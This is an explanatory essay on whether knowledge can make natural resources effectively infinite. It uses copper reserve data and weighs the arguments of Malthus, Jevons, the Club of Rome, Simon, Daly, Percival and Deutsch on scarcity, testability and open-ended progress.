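# Can Knowledge Make Resources Effectively Infinite, and Can Open-Ended Progress Guide Action?

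## What the dispute is about

Economists, ecologists and philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about whether a finite planet limits what people can produce and consume. The American economist Julian Simon and the British physicist David Deutsch are prominent defenders of the view that it need not. They argue that people create resources by learning how to use things, so usable resources can keep growing as long as knowledge does. Opponents call this view cornucopian, after the horn of plenty in Greek myth, though many people given that label reject it. Neo-Malthusians, named after the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, expect population and consumption to run into limits set by a finite Earth. Other critics, who do not forecast shortages, object that the cornucopian claim is true only by definition, that it is too vague to guide decisions, or that it draws attention away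 from environmental damage and inequality.

### Copper: stock, reserve and service

Copper is a useful example, because the records are long and the question "how much is there?" has three different answers.

One answer is the physical stock, meaning all the copper that exists, whether or not anyone can use it. Nobody has measured it, but geologists have estimated the copper in deposits rich enough to interest a miner. *Copper* (Flanagan 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, gave 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and about 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones, both as of 2015. *Mineral resources* (Meinert, Robinson and Nassar 2016), also from the USGS, cited estimates of undiscovered copper as high as forty times the identified amount, against a little over twice in Flanagan's summary. The gap suggests how uncertain such figures are. Even the highest covers only a small part of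 what Meinert and colleagues call "all there is".

The reserve is much smaller. It is the part of the stock that has been found and is worth extracting at today's prices and with today's methods. Flanagan put the world's copper reserve at 980 million tonnes. Mines produced about 23 million tonnes in 2025, so the reserve would last about 43 years if nothing changed.

According to USGS (2026), copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since dug up about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times as much, yet reserves stood at 980 million tonnes in 2024. About 1.4 billion tonnes must therefore have been added to reserves, while the copper left in the ground fell by the 712 million tonnes mined.

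Copper reserves can grow when prospectors find new deposits, when higher prices make poor ore worth mining, or when better methods make it worth mining without a price rise. The economists William Baumol and Sue Anne Batey Blackman illustrate the effect of better methods with an oil example in their Econlib encyclopedia entry on natural resources. Suppose a Texas oilfield holds 10 million barrels, of which drillers in 1960 can recover 40 percent, or 4 million. By 2000 they have used up half a million barrels, but new techniques let them recover 80 percent of the remaining 9.5 million, or 7.6 million. The amount of recoverable oil has risen by 90 percent, even though the field contains less oil than before.

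Mining companies also have a commercial reason not to prove more ore than they need, since drilling costs money now and ore for the 2070s earns nothing for decades. USGS therefore describes reserves as a "working inventory", and the number of years they would last partly reflects how far ahead companies plan. *Long Term Availability of Copper*, a briefing from the International Copper Study Group (ICSG), gives an average of 38 years of reserves since 1960. The totals are also less certain than they look, because USGS compiles them from governments, companies and trade journals, whose definitions differ. Flanagan's table lists 100 million tonnes for Australia, but a footnote gives 27 million under the code that companies on the Australian stock exchange must follow.

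The remaining answer is measured in resource services rather than tonnes. Copper's resource services are what people want it for, which is carrying electricity, messages, water and heat. Hardly anyone wants the metal for its own sake. Simon, Weinrauch and Moore based their economics of minerals on this idea in *The Reserves of Extracted Resources*, where they held that a mineral's value comes from the service people get from it. How much service copper can give depends on how well engineers use each tonne and on what else can do the same job. Flanagan lists the substitutes by use: optical fibre in telecommunications, aluminium in power cables and car radiators, and plastic in drains and water pipes. A telephone company that lays fibre leaves copper free for jobs that need it more. Simon concluded that nobody can know, even in principle, how much service a natural resource will eventually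 give. The passage is from *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996), and DBx (2023) quotes it on the economics blog Cafe Hayek.

Simon therefore used the word "resource" for matter or energy that people know how to use. In a footnote reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, he wrote that copper and oil were not resources until people discovered uses for them and ways to extract them. The USGS uses a narrower, more geological definition: a concentration of material in or on the Earth's crust that people can extract economically, now or potentially. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because one person is talking about tonnes in the ground and another about the services those materials provide.

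### The near-term, finite-stock and cosmic claims

"Resources are effectively infinite" can mean at least three things, and they differ greatly in strength.

The near-term claim is that, over any period planners care about, new knowledge will expand supplies at least as fast as demand grows. The claim does not require infinite resources, and it could hold for two hundred years and then fail. The relevant evidence is the historical record of prices, extraction costs, reserves, and how earlier forecasts turned out. The copper record since 1970 supports it, while several decades of rising costs despite heavy research would count against it. According to a study from the IIED, an environment and development institute in London, depletion tends to raise the cost of a mineral and new technology tends to lower it, so availability can improve or worsen depending on which effect is larger.

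The finite-stock claim is that a fixed physical stock can yield an unlimited total of resource services, because knowledge keeps raising the service people get from each unit. This is arithmetically possible. Suppose a country has 100 tonnes of copper and uses 50 in the first year, 25 in the second, 12.5 in the third, and so on. It never uses up all 100 tonnes. If its engineers also double the service from each tonne every year, the country gets the same amount of service every year for ever, so the total grows without limit.

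The same arithmetic shows that the claim holds only if the service from each tonne rises without bound. If people use *R* tonnes in a given year and get *A* units of service from each, total service is the sum of *A* × *R* over all years, and the sum of *R* can never exceed the stock, *S*. If *A* has any ceiling, however high, total service cannot exceed that ceiling multiplied by *S*. Recycling fits the same formula, since a tonne that people use five times gives more service per tonne. Better extraction cannot raise *A* without bound by itself, because drillers in the Texas example can never recover more than 100 percent of the oil. The relevant evidence comes from economic models of how easily other inputs, such as machinery, can replace a dwindling material, and from physics, which bears on how little matter or energy a given service can take. Records of past reserves are of little help,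 because *A* can rise for a long time and still have a ceiling.

The cosmic claim is that no law of nature sets a final limit on the resources that knowledge can make available. It does not assume a fixed stock of resources, since people might one day use the matter and energy of other planets and stars. The evidence relevant to it comes from physics and cosmology, not from the price of copper.

Writers on both sides conflate these claims. Simon and colleagues compiled data on reserves since 1950, found that reserves had risen, and added in a personal afterword that the trends were consistent with all natural resources becoming "less scarce indefinitely". The data concern the near-term claim, while "indefinitely" is part of one of the others. They did refer readers to a separate article for the philosophical grounds. As the Econlib biography of Simon describes it, his argument that the Earth's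 boundaries do not make resources finite depends on the possibility of using materials from beyond the Earth, which turns a claim about a fixed stock into a cosmic one.

Pessimists make the opposite mistake when they take the fact that the stock is finite as evidence that shortage is near. Meinert and colleagues argue that many forecasts of exhaustion failed because they confused reserves with everything that exists, and they estimate that identified copper is about twice what the world will need through 2050. They also warn that disasters or political trouble can interrupt supply at any time, so a large stock does not guarantee adequate supply in the near term either.

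### From Malthus to Deutsch

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that unchecked population grows by multiplication while the food supply grows only by addition, so hunger and misery must hold numbers down. He was answering writers who predicted boundless improvement, among them the French philosopher Condorcet, who had suggested that the human lifespan would lengthen without any assignable end. Malthus compared this to sheep breeding. Breeders of the Leicestershire flock wanted sheep with small heads and small legs, and had made progress. Nobody could say how small the heads might become, but Malthus was sure they would never be as small as a rat's. He wrote that one must distinguish between "an unlimited progress, and a progress where the limit is merely undefined".

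The English economist William Stanley Jevons extended the worry from food to fuel in *The Coal Question* (1865). He called Britain's coal mines "literally inexhaustible" but feared that coal would become expensive, since each generation would have to dig deeper than the last. He calculated that if consumption kept multiplying at its current rate for somewhat more than a century, the average mine would be 4,000 feet deep and ordinary coal would cost much more than the finest coal of his day. He did not expect more efficient engines to help, because they would make coal more profitable to use and so increase demand for it. He also doubted that anyone would find a more powerful substitute. Oil, gas and nuclear power have since taken over most of the work that coal did in Britain.

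The best-known modern statement of the pessimistic case is the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model linking population, food, industrial output, pollution and the depletion of nonrenewable resources. The team concluded that the Earth probably could not support then-current rates of growth much beyond 2100, even with advanced technology.

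Part of the case was a formula. If a reserve would last *s* years at constant use, but use grows at a rate *r* each year, the reserve lasts ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. The Club of Rome volume gave a copper reserve of 308 million tons, which matches the USGS figure of 280 million tonnes if the table counts in American short tons. That reserve would have lasted 36 years at constant use, but 21 years with use growing at 4.6 percent a year. At the same growth rate, five times the reserve would have lasted only 48 years.

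Readers often took these figures for predictions. The team did call the shorter number a probable lifetime if growth continued, but immediately cautioned that ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitution would all affect the outcome. In the fuller model, which included those factors, chromium extraction nearly stopped after 125 years, and doubling the reserve delayed that by only 20 years.

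Copper departed from the table because reserves grew, as cornucopians stress, and because demand grew far more slowly than the 4.6 percent a year used in the formula. The table implies use of roughly 8 million tonnes a year around 1970, which would have grown to more than 90 million by 2025 at that rate. In 2025, mines produced 23 million tonnes, and refineries, which also process scrap, produced about 29 million.

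Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) was largely a reply to forecasts of this kind. Simon had once been a pessimist about population, but changed his mind after reading the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse, who found that the cost of extracting minerals had fallen for decades. In the book he argued that all other resources depend on human ingenuity. In 1980 he had bet the ecologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper within ten years. Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) took the idea much further. Deutsch holds that people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve, provided they create the right knowledge, and that they can create knowledge without limit.

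Baumol and Blackman note that concern has shifted from running out of materials to the effects of extracting and burning them, above all global warming. Plentiful coal and oil can make warming worse.

### Two complaints about vagueness

Critics often call the cornucopian position vague, and they may mean either of two quite different things.

One complaint is that nobody can test the claim about resources. Suppose the price of copper doubles and stays high for ten years. A defender can reply that high prices will lead people to find new methods and that the knowledge has not arrived yet, and can give the same reply if the price doubles again. A forecast that resources will grow "indefinitely" has no date, so nobody can check it. And if "resource" just means whatever people know how to use, then learning to use something new adds to resources by definition, whatever happens to the price or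 the environment. Some pessimistic claims have the same weakness, since "growth must stop eventually" has no date either. *The Limits to Growth*, however, gave a date and a condition that later readers can check. It stated that most of the important nonrenewable materials would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially.

The other complaint is about the ideal of open-ended progress, which means improving by solving one problem after another, with no final state as the goal. A related policy, protopianism, is to fix the most urgent known problems one by one without aiming at an overall vision of society. Supporters see the lack of a final goal as an advantage, because nobody knows enough to design a perfect society in advance. Critics object that it is hard to choose between projects without one. For example, a government might have money for only one of three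 projects: a copper recycling plant, a new mine beside a river, or research into aluminium cables. Each would solve a problem, add some knowledge, and create new problems for somebody. With no final state to aim at, the government cannot ask which project brings it closest, so it needs another way to decide which problem matters most.

Either complaint could be right without the other. Even if someone proved the near-term claim for copper, the government would still not know whether to build the mine or what it owed the people downstream. And a perfect rule for choosing among the three projects would not settle how much service the world's copper can eventually provide.

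## The argument that knowledge creates resources

The idea that people make resources rather than find them predates Simon. Econlib (2012) credits it to the economist Erich Zimmermann in 1933 and quotes a 1987 article by Tom DeGregori, *Resources Are Not; They Become*. Simon added a theory of why people should make resources faster than they use them up, and the blunter conclusion that natural resources are not finite. In *My Critics and I*, an epilogue he drafted for the 1996 edition of *The Ultimate Resource*, he described much of his core argument as settled wisdom among economists. He thought his treatment of resources was new mainly because he offered more data and said outright that resources are not finite.

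The theory could be right even if "not finite" is a mistake, so it helps to take them separately.

### How a shortage can increase supply

Simon summarised his theory many times, for example in a piece for physicists (Simon, in *Resources and Population*, 1996) and in *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, a draft chapter for the 1996 edition. Put together, these summaries give the following argument:

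1. When population or income grows, people want more of a resource, and in the short run it becomes scarcer.
2. Scarcity raises the price.
3. The higher price gives people a reason to look for new deposits, use less, and invent substitutes.
4. Most of those who try fail, at their own expense, but in a free society some eventually succeed.
5. The solutions outlast the shortage, so people end up with a cheaper supply than if the shortage had never happened.
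6. No law of logic or physics stops the same thing from happening again after every later shortage.

Simon used "scarce" to mean costly. He wrote in the book's opening chapter (reprinted by the bookseller eCampus) that consumers care what they must pay for the services they want, and that how much iron or oil is in the ground "couldn't matter less" to them.

He acknowledged that earlier generations may be worse off. He imagined Robinson Crusoe, renamed Alpha, sharing his island with a second settler, Gamma. Copper is probably harder for Alpha to get because Gamma wants some too, and Alpha's child Beta would probably have been better off if Gamma had never come. Later generations gain because they inherit the mining methods and substitutes that the extra demand and the extra mind produced. Someone who cares mostly about the next thirty years could therefore accept the whole theory and still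 regret the extra demand.

A larger population can also get more use out of the same metal. Simon's example was a copper jug containing a genie. Two families at opposite ends of the Earth could rarely use it, but a dense population could pass it quickly from hand to hand.

The first four steps are ordinary economics. The argument depends mostly on the fifth, because search might only bring the price back to where it started, or part of the way. Suppose the cheap oilfields on land run low and drillers learn to work in deep water. Even with this new knowledge, the oil may cost more than it used to. Simon's historical example was energy in England, where people turned from expensive wood to coal and later to oil, and each time kept the better fuel. This explains how a price can end up lower than it started, but it doesn't explain why that would always happen.

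Simon partly conceded the point. On energy, he wrote that the long-run effect of a larger population on scarcity is "theoretically indeterminate", since it depends on whether discoveries outweigh the added demand. On copper, he accepted that a rise in costs was logically possible, but thought past prices made a fall "the better guess". The fifth step is therefore a generalisation from history, and it depends on the price record for support.

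In *The Grand Theory*, another draft chapter, Simon looked for a deeper reason. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that societies inherit rules and customs that helped earlier groups survive. Simon reasoned that groups whose habits used up more than they created would have died out, so the survivors' habits must create more than they use up. His examples included markets, schools, libraries and laboratories.

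The weakness of this argument is that members of any society could have made it until the year their society collapsed. Survival shows that inherited habits were good enough for past conditions, population sizes and rates of resource use. Simon recognized this problem, granting that some human groups had disappeared and that the short history of pollution control leaves "room to wonder" whether people have yet learned to deal with pollution reliably.

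Simon also had to explain why anyone should expect inventions to keep coming. He compared invention with cheese-making: nobody can prove that labour, capital and milk will produce cheese tomorrow, but they always have, and firms that pay engineers to find a faster way of milking cows usually get one. He accepted that extra effort on a single problem brings smaller and smaller returns, but thought that entirely new technologies start the process again. He also thought that only a lack of problems was likely to stop the growth of knowledge about resources, and a shortage is itself a problem. The comparison gives a good reason to expect some inventions, but Simon's theory also needs them to be big enough, and to arrive early enough, to outweigh depletion and rising demand.

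### Copper and the one-inch line

Simon's case that copper is "not finite" depends on whether it can be counted, not on prices or inventors. In the 1981 edition he argued that a one-inch line has a finite length, since it has two ends, but that the number of points on it is not finite, because points have no size and so nobody can count them. "Similarly", he wrote, the quantity of copper that will ever be available is not finite, because nobody could make an appropriate count of it even in principle. Other materials can do copper's job, which makes it unclear what to count as copper. People might also make copper, or something equivalent, out of other materials, and he saw no boundary to the places it might come from. He said much the same of oil. Nobody knows how many wells will eventually produce it, so the supply is "not meaningfully finite".

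This argument rests on Simon's view that a quantity should enter the discussion only if someone could measure it. In *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, also a draft chapter, he rejected the idea that the supply of oil is whatever a complete survey of the Earth would find, because nobody can carry out such a survey. That leaves the oil people know about now or can forecast finding, and those amounts change.

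In the Cato Institute's *Natural Resources Aren't Finite*, he also gave a tactical reason for refusing to admit, as well-wishers had urged, that resources are limited by the planet's capacities. He said that if he admitted to only seven billion years of remaining energy, some doomsayer would calculate backward and declare energy finite for next year.

The American economist Herman Daly, who argued for an economy that stops growing in physical size, reviewed Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 1982. The libertarian writer David McDonagh reprints the full review below his response, *A Reply to Herman Daly's criticism of Julian Simon's The Ultimate Resource*.

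Daly began with seven gallons of oil in seven one-gallon cans, which are countable and finite. If he poured one gallon into each of the seven seas and waited a year, nobody could then count them. By Simon's reasoning, the oil would have become infinite, which Daly called "straightforward nonsense". Being unable to count a quantity reflects a gap in people's knowledge and doesn't show whether the quantity has a limit.

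Daly thought Simon correctly distinguished a line of endless length from a line of fixed length that can be divided endlessly, but forgot the distinction as soon as he reached copper. Daly compared the mistake to the paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, from the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno. The tortoise has a head start, and each time Achilles reaches the point where it was, it has moved on a little, so he seems never to catch up. But the endless series of gaps adds up to a finite distance, and he does catch up.

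On Daly's account, copper works the same way. If a country has 100 tonnes of copper and 100 tonnes of aluminium, and its engineers learn to make power cables from aluminium, its supply of cable metal rises from 100 tonnes to 200. Learning to use a third metal would raise the total again, but the total can never exceed all the metal the country has. Daly concluded that a finite set stays finite however people redraw the divisions inside it. Simon could assert that the whole set is infinite, but substitution would not prove it.

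Daly added that Simon never said what substitution would cost, and that endless substitutes would be wonderful at falling cost but not at rising cost. Simon had relied on *The Age of Substitutability* (1976) by H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg, who argued that society could live on nearly inexhaustible materials such as iron, aluminium, glass and cement, with exceptions including phosphorus and fossil fuels. Daly pointed out that Goeller and Weinberg assumed cheap, abundant energy and an end to growth, with world population settling at two and a half times its 1970s level and energy use at twelve times.

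He also argued that if people can raise the service from each unit of material without limit, governments should be willing to restrict the flow of materials, since that would encourage the necessary inventions. Simon's own theory gives this argument some support, because it holds that high prices prompt invention, and a restriction would raise prices. A defender of Simon could answer that the restriction would impose a real cost now to get inventions that the market would prompt anyway once they were worth having.

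McDonagh replies that Daly attacked a claim Simon never made. Economists distinguish the physical material from the economic resource, which depends on what people can do with the material. Copper's uses can't be measured the way its weight can, because people will reuse it, improve on it and replace it in ways they cannot yet foresee. McDonagh writes that stones are finite but the uses of stone are not, and rejects the comparison with Zeno because Zeno's line has two known ends. McDonagh also gives the example of Frank Sinatra, who added more to the economy than whole factories of workers while consuming no more than an ordinary man needs.

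McDonagh is largely right about what Simon meant. The Cato Institute article says that the services of copper are not "economically" finite, and that the number of copper atoms in the Earth's crust is not a useful definition of copper. So the seven gallons do not refute the claim that the uses of oil might be unlimited. But moving from tonnes to services does not repair the inference, because being unable to count future services does not show that they are unlimited. McDonagh explains infinity as "just lots that is not practically countable", but by that definition the sand on a beach is infinite. He also appeals to the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others, but that proof cannot show that the services of copper form an infinite set.

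Simon eventually backed away from the line. In the epilogue he called it a "merely linguistic illustration" and said he probably should have left out "this excursion into pure logic". But he kept the line, and DBx quotes it from page 64 of the same edition. He also repeated the underlying mistake on a larger scale, writing that the cosmos is not finite in the dictionary sense because nobody can state its size. Malthus had warned against this mistake when he distinguished unlimited progress from progress whose limit is merely undefined.

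Simon's better argument in the epilogue is that no one would expect falling prices and growing substitution from a finite system. He denied believing in infinite substitutability and claimed only that people find more and cheaper substitutes over time. Daly answered that the price data cover a period of "mineralogical bonanza" and cannot show what comes afterwards. The Texas oilfield supports Daly, because its recoverable oil grew by 90 percent while the field was emptying. A finite stock can therefore produce the trend that Simon thought it could not.

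The argument still shows that nobody can use the tonnes in the ground to calculate when copper will run short, because nobody knows how much use people will get from it in total. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Cafe Hayek (2018) quotes, Simon presented his view as a choice of outlook, writing that over a long enough horizon "it makes sense to treat the system as not fixed". That is a reasonable working assumption for many purposes, but it does not prove that the system has no limit.

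The line example contains one sound idea. An inch can be halved endlessly, and if each piece gave as much service as the one before, a finite inch would give unlimited service. This is the finite-stock claim again. The endless halving follows from geometry, but whether a wire with half the copper can always do the same work depends on physics and engineering.

### Theories as resources

In *The Metaphysics of Scarcity*, the philosopher Ray Percival (1996) tried to explain why the uses of a material might have no end. He started from the philosopher of science Karl Popper's division of everything that exists into three "worlds": physical things (World 1), mental states (World 2), and abstract products of the mind, such as theories and numbers (World 3). A resource belongs to all three. The copper in a television is a physical thing, but it is a resource only because somebody wants a television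 and a theory of electrical conduction explains how copper can help make one work.

Unlike metal, a theory applies everywhere, and people can copy it without losing anything. The theory of the wheel is as useful on the Moon as on Earth. Each extra farmer on a crowded field adds less, but a thousand engineers can use the same theory without getting in each other's way. Economists call theories non-rival because any number of people can use them at once without using them up.

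Percival mainly argues that a theory contains more than its inventor can know. People invented numbers for counting, for example, and later used them to build calendars and computers. He supports this with a logical argument about any theory *t* and an endless list of statements *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, any two of which contradict each other and none of which implies *t*. The theory implies "*t* or *a*", "*t* or *b*", and so on down the list. No two of these consequences are equivalent, so *t* has infinitely many.

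Percival says this is not much use by itself. "Copper conducts electricity" implies that copper conducts electricity or the Moon is made of cheese, but that consequence has no practical use. He therefore adds Popper's idea that a theory also rules things out. Newton's theory of gravity contradicts Einstein's, so it implies that Einstein's is false. Newton could not have known this, because nobody had yet thought of Einstein's theory. The content of Newton's theory therefore went far beyond anything in his mind.

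This argument shows that nobody can fully explore a theory, but it applies equally to bad theories. Astrology also has infinitely many consequences and rules out theories that nobody has yet invented. Infinite content therefore cannot be what makes a theory useful, and people might want only a modest number of a theory's infinitely many consequences.

Percival faces a version of this objection. The economist Fritz Machlup had suggested that possible combinations of inventions grow geometrically as inventions accumulate. Percival imagines a sceptic replying that inventions are like melodies, and that the number of melodies a person could tell apart is huge but finite. He answers that two inventions can combine in endless ways, because each draws on a theory with endless content. The sceptic can still ask how many of those combinations are worth making. In his conclusion, Percival accepts that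 even if an invention has infinitely many applications, not all of them are economic. He offers the claim that resources are infinite in the long run as a conjecture, with an explanation of how it could be true, not as a proof.

He makes another concession relevant to the finite-stock claim. He imagines people using up a mineral for ever while the service from each unit keeps rising, and says the only limit might be "the atomic nature of matter". Copying a theory takes almost no material, but each new wheel needs its own wood or steel, and no wheel can use less than some minimum amount. If the service from each atom has a ceiling, so does the total service from a fixed number of atoms.

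Percival also borrows Popper's argument that nobody can predict a radically new idea, because whoever predicted it would already have it. This counts against pessimists who assume that future technology will look like today's, but it also means that optimists can't promise that the idea people need will arrive in time.

### Deutsch and the limits set by nature

Deutsch arrives at a similar conclusion from physics. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that any change people might want to make to the physical world, such as turning sand into computer chips or making Mars habitable, is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge.

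Deutsch argues that there is no third possibility. If no law forbade some change, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, that permanent failure would itself be a regularity in nature that scientists could test and explain. Such a regularity is what people mean by a law of nature, so a law would forbid the change after all. Critics complain that this makes the principle true by definition. Deutsch also claims that humans can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand, and can build whatever tools that understanding requires, so a lack of intelligence would never permanently stop them.

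If this is right, a lack of materials is never a basic obstacle. If coal runs out, people who know enough can get energy elsewhere. Brett Hall, an Australian podcaster who explains Deutsch's ideas for a general audience, argues in ToKCast's *Are we running out of resources?* that coal is finite but "resources in general are not", because knowledge turns a useless rock into electricity.

Deutsch's principle does not imply that anybody will have the knowledge by a given date or be able to afford to use it. He holds that problems are inevitable as well as soluble, and that people may fail to solve them. His principle also allows for limits on time and materials. For example, it may be possible to make a hundred tonnes of copper in a year with one set of equipment, and impossible with another.

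Deutsch uses the principle to attack "Spaceship Earth", an image that became popular in the 1960s. It presents the planet as a ship carrying humanity through a hostile universe, with limited stores and a delicate life-support system that passengers must not damage. Simon had already called the image "dramatic but irrelevant", because it assumes that the ship left port with a countable amount of each resource. Deutsch objects mainly to the idea of a life-support system, which he says the Earth's environment does not provide any more than it provides radio telescopes. Someone left outdoors on a winter night in Oxfordshire, where he lives, without clothes, fire or shelter would probably die. The county is habitable because people know how to make coats, houses and heating. Even in East Africa, where humans evolved, most people lived hard and short lives, and they depended on what they knew about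 tools and hunting.

Daly would not accept this, since he complained that Simon ignored the "ecological life-support services" that other species provide. The two positions are partly compatible, though. Deutsch shows that people need more than the natural environment to stay alive, but not that they can do without it. The person in Oxfordshire needs a coat, and also the oxygen that plants release and the insects that pollinate crops. Deutsch can answer that with enough knowledge people could replace those too, as astronauts already do on a tiny scale. But what might be possible one day is no reason to be careless with insects now.

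As an extreme case, Deutsch considers a region of space between the galaxies. It is dark, extremely cold, and one of the emptiest places there is, but a cube of it about the size of the solar system contains more than a billion tonnes of matter, nearly all of it hydrogen. People with the right knowledge could gather the hydrogen, fuse it into heavier elements, and use the energy released for light and heat. They could build a space station from the heavier elements, with laboratories and telescopes. They could live there and go on learning, since light from distant galaxies would still reach them to study.

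If people could make a home in a place that empty, then whether a place is habitable depends mostly on what its inhabitants know. This is persuasive as a claim about what is possible. But the colonists would need to bring a great deal of equipment made somewhere with easier materials, and the thought experiment doesn't explain how a normal industrial economy could reach that point. A billion tonnes of matter is also finite. A colony that kept growing would have to keep moving on to new cubes, so the experiment supports the cosmic claim only if people can keep reaching new matter. That depends on the universe's expansion and its store of usable energy.

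### Knowledge as the only bottleneck

Deutsch presented these ideas in a July 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article written with Marian Tupy, the editor of Human Progress, which has republished it. They begin with the familiar observation that world population has grown eightfold since 1800 and no metal or mineral has run out. An aluminium can weighed close to three ounces in the late 1950s and weighs less than half an ounce today. People once lit their homes with candles made from sperm-whale wax, and switched to electric light long before the whales might have run out. If lithium becomes scarce, batteries can use sodium, which is far more common.

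They then argue that using a metal does not destroy it. Apart from a tiny amount sent into space, all the metal people have ever mined is still on Earth. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, borrowed 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to make wire for electromagnets and later returned virtually all of it.

The silver is a favourable example because it sat in guarded buildings, in large pieces, and its owner wanted it back. If people recover 90 percent of a metal each time they use it, one tonne provides the equivalent of ten tonnes of use in total, and at 99 percent it provides a hundred. Recycling can therefore greatly extend a fixed supply, but it cannot make it endless unless recovery is perfect.

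Tupy and Deutsch next argue that people can make new atoms. In 1919 the physicist Ernest Rutherford turned nitrogen into oxygen, and physicists have since turned lead into gold, though the process takes far too much energy to compete with mining. Simon had written that nothing physical prevented such transmutation and that it was "only a cost factor". Critics often treated this as his silliest idea. According to Crooked Timber's *Since the beginning of time, right-leaning technophiles have yearned to blow up suns* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond listed Simon's sentence "Copper can be made from other elements" among the failed predictions of anti-environmentalists. Simon's sentence is correct as physics but, as Daly said in 1982, the cost is what matters. Tupy and Deutsch answer that energy is "bound to" become cheaper, through better solar panels or fusion, until people can make any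 element they like from hydrogen. That is a forecast, and most of the argument about transmutation depends on it. They acknowledge that getting rid of waste heat would become the hard part.

They are most convincing about the present. They grant the common-sense objection that a planet has a finite number of atoms, but reply that it describes a future too distant to bear on present-day policy. They write that today's bottleneck is "knowledge of how to use them to our benefit", including practical engineering knowledge. This mostly near-term claim is plausible for many materials, although a mining company may know how to dig a mine and still need money, permits and years of construction. They close with a much stronger claim, that knowledge will always be the only bottleneck and that nothing prevents people from creating it faster. The article's examples of cans, candles and batteries do not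 show this.

If learning is the only way people replace the resources they use up, a society that stops learning but keeps mining and burning will eventually run short. Jason Crawford, the American founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, took up this point in a 2025 restatement of the argument, in which he treats stagnation, rather than depletion, as the danger to fear. People who share his concern will want more research and fewer obstacles to building things, rather than reduced use of copper.

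Simon noticed that people's time was becoming scarcer by his own measure, because wages were rising almost everywhere even as the population grew. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, quotes this remark and adds that rising wages are mostly good news, but that there will be fewer new workers, and so fewer potential inventors. It also says there is evidence that research has become less productive. Simon thought that a larger population helped supply because more people could work on each shortage. If he was right, a shrinking population should make the next shortage harder to solve.

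## Whether the claim can be tested

Percival believes that resources are infinite in the long run, in the sense that for every increase in scarcity there is at least one invention or discovery that will more than make up for it. He accepts that no observation could refute this belief taken by itself.

Following Popper, Percival holds that only a report of an observable event at a definite place and time can refute a theory. His example is that a red ball lies within a metre of the entrance to Bolton's central library. A copper shortage from 2030 to 2060 would not contradict the claim, because the claim sets no limit on how long the invention may take. He adds that it is unclear whether the invention must also make up for the wait, since people would rather have cheap copper now than in thirty years.

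He finds the opposite claim, that scarcity will at some point increase irreversibly, no easier to test. Two centuries of cheap copper do not refute it, because the turning point may still lie ahead. A long shortage does not prove it either, because nobody can observe that a shortage is permanent.

The claims that every shortage ends and that some shortage never does are more or less opposites. Someone would have to watch a shortage for ever to refute the first, and check every shortage there will ever be to refute the second. "All swans are white" is much easier to refute, because it takes only one black swan.

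Simon thought that a measurable definition of "finite" would solve the problem. Percival replies that a claim can include measurements and still be untestable. For example, someone might claim that somewhere there is an iridium cylinder exactly one centimetre across and one metre long. However much of the universe people searched without finding it, the cylinder might be in the part they had not searched.

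### An untestable premise inside a testable theory

Percival defends the claim by pointing out that scientists routinely use premises that can't be tested alone but can produce predictions when combined with others. One of his examples is that no experiment can refute a system of geometry by itself, but Einstein's theory of gravity uses one to make predictions that astronomers can check. Percival argues that the premise of infinite resources is likewise part of Simon's larger theory of how shortages lead to inventions, which is testable. He grants that this theory explains price trends only in outline and could not predict the price of gold two months from now.

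The comparison with Einstein holds only if Simon's predictions need the premise, as Einstein's predictions about the planets need the geometry. But Simon's theory would predict much the same for the next fifty years if "people will more than make up for every shortage" were replaced with "people will more than make up for most shortages over the next fifty years". The word "every" adds nothing that anyone alive could check. The stronger claim may still be useful for guiding research, as Percival mentions, since an engineer who believes that a substitute exists has a reason to keep looking for it.

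Percival also suggests testable versions of the claim. On the pessimistic version, resources will consistently become scarcer, as measured by real prices over twenty-year periods. On the optimistic version, inventions will more than make up for any increase in scarcity within twenty years. If the real price of copper rose for thirty years and then fell for thirty, both versions would be false.

The optimistic version may already have failed for timber. In the review that McDonagh reprints, Daly points out that Barnett and Morse found timber to be the one important exception to falling resource prices between 1870 and 1957. Unless timber's whole price rise came in the last twenty years of that period, the shortage lasted longer than Percival's version allows. Daly complains that Simon judged minerals by their price but timber by how much of it was growing, which made both look less scarce.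 A pessimist, he says, could do the reverse and judge minerals by the quantity left in the ground and timber by its price. McDonagh answers that Simon mainly used price because that is how economists measure scarcity, but this doesn't explain why Simon stopped using price for timber.

### Is Deutsch's principle a tautology?

A different objection to Deutsch's principle is that it sounds like a tautology. In *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an admirer with doubts observes that "problems may be solved if we know how" seems to mean that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. He answers that Deutsch means nothing except the laws of nature permanently stops people from learning how to do something. *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's book, gives much the same answer.

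In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch proposes to restate physics in terms of which changes someone or something could bring about and which are impossible. He agrees with Popper that the testable content of a law is what it forbids. For example, we might explain a perpetual motion machine's failure by an axle that pushes too weakly on a wheel, or by the conservation of energy. Both explanations are true, but only the second rules out every such machine. By this standard, Deutsch's principle has content, because it rules out any change that breaks no law of nature yet remains out of reach whatever people learn.

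Some scientists think such barriers exist. The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond the human brain, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. A science journalist agrees with Rees in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, because natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

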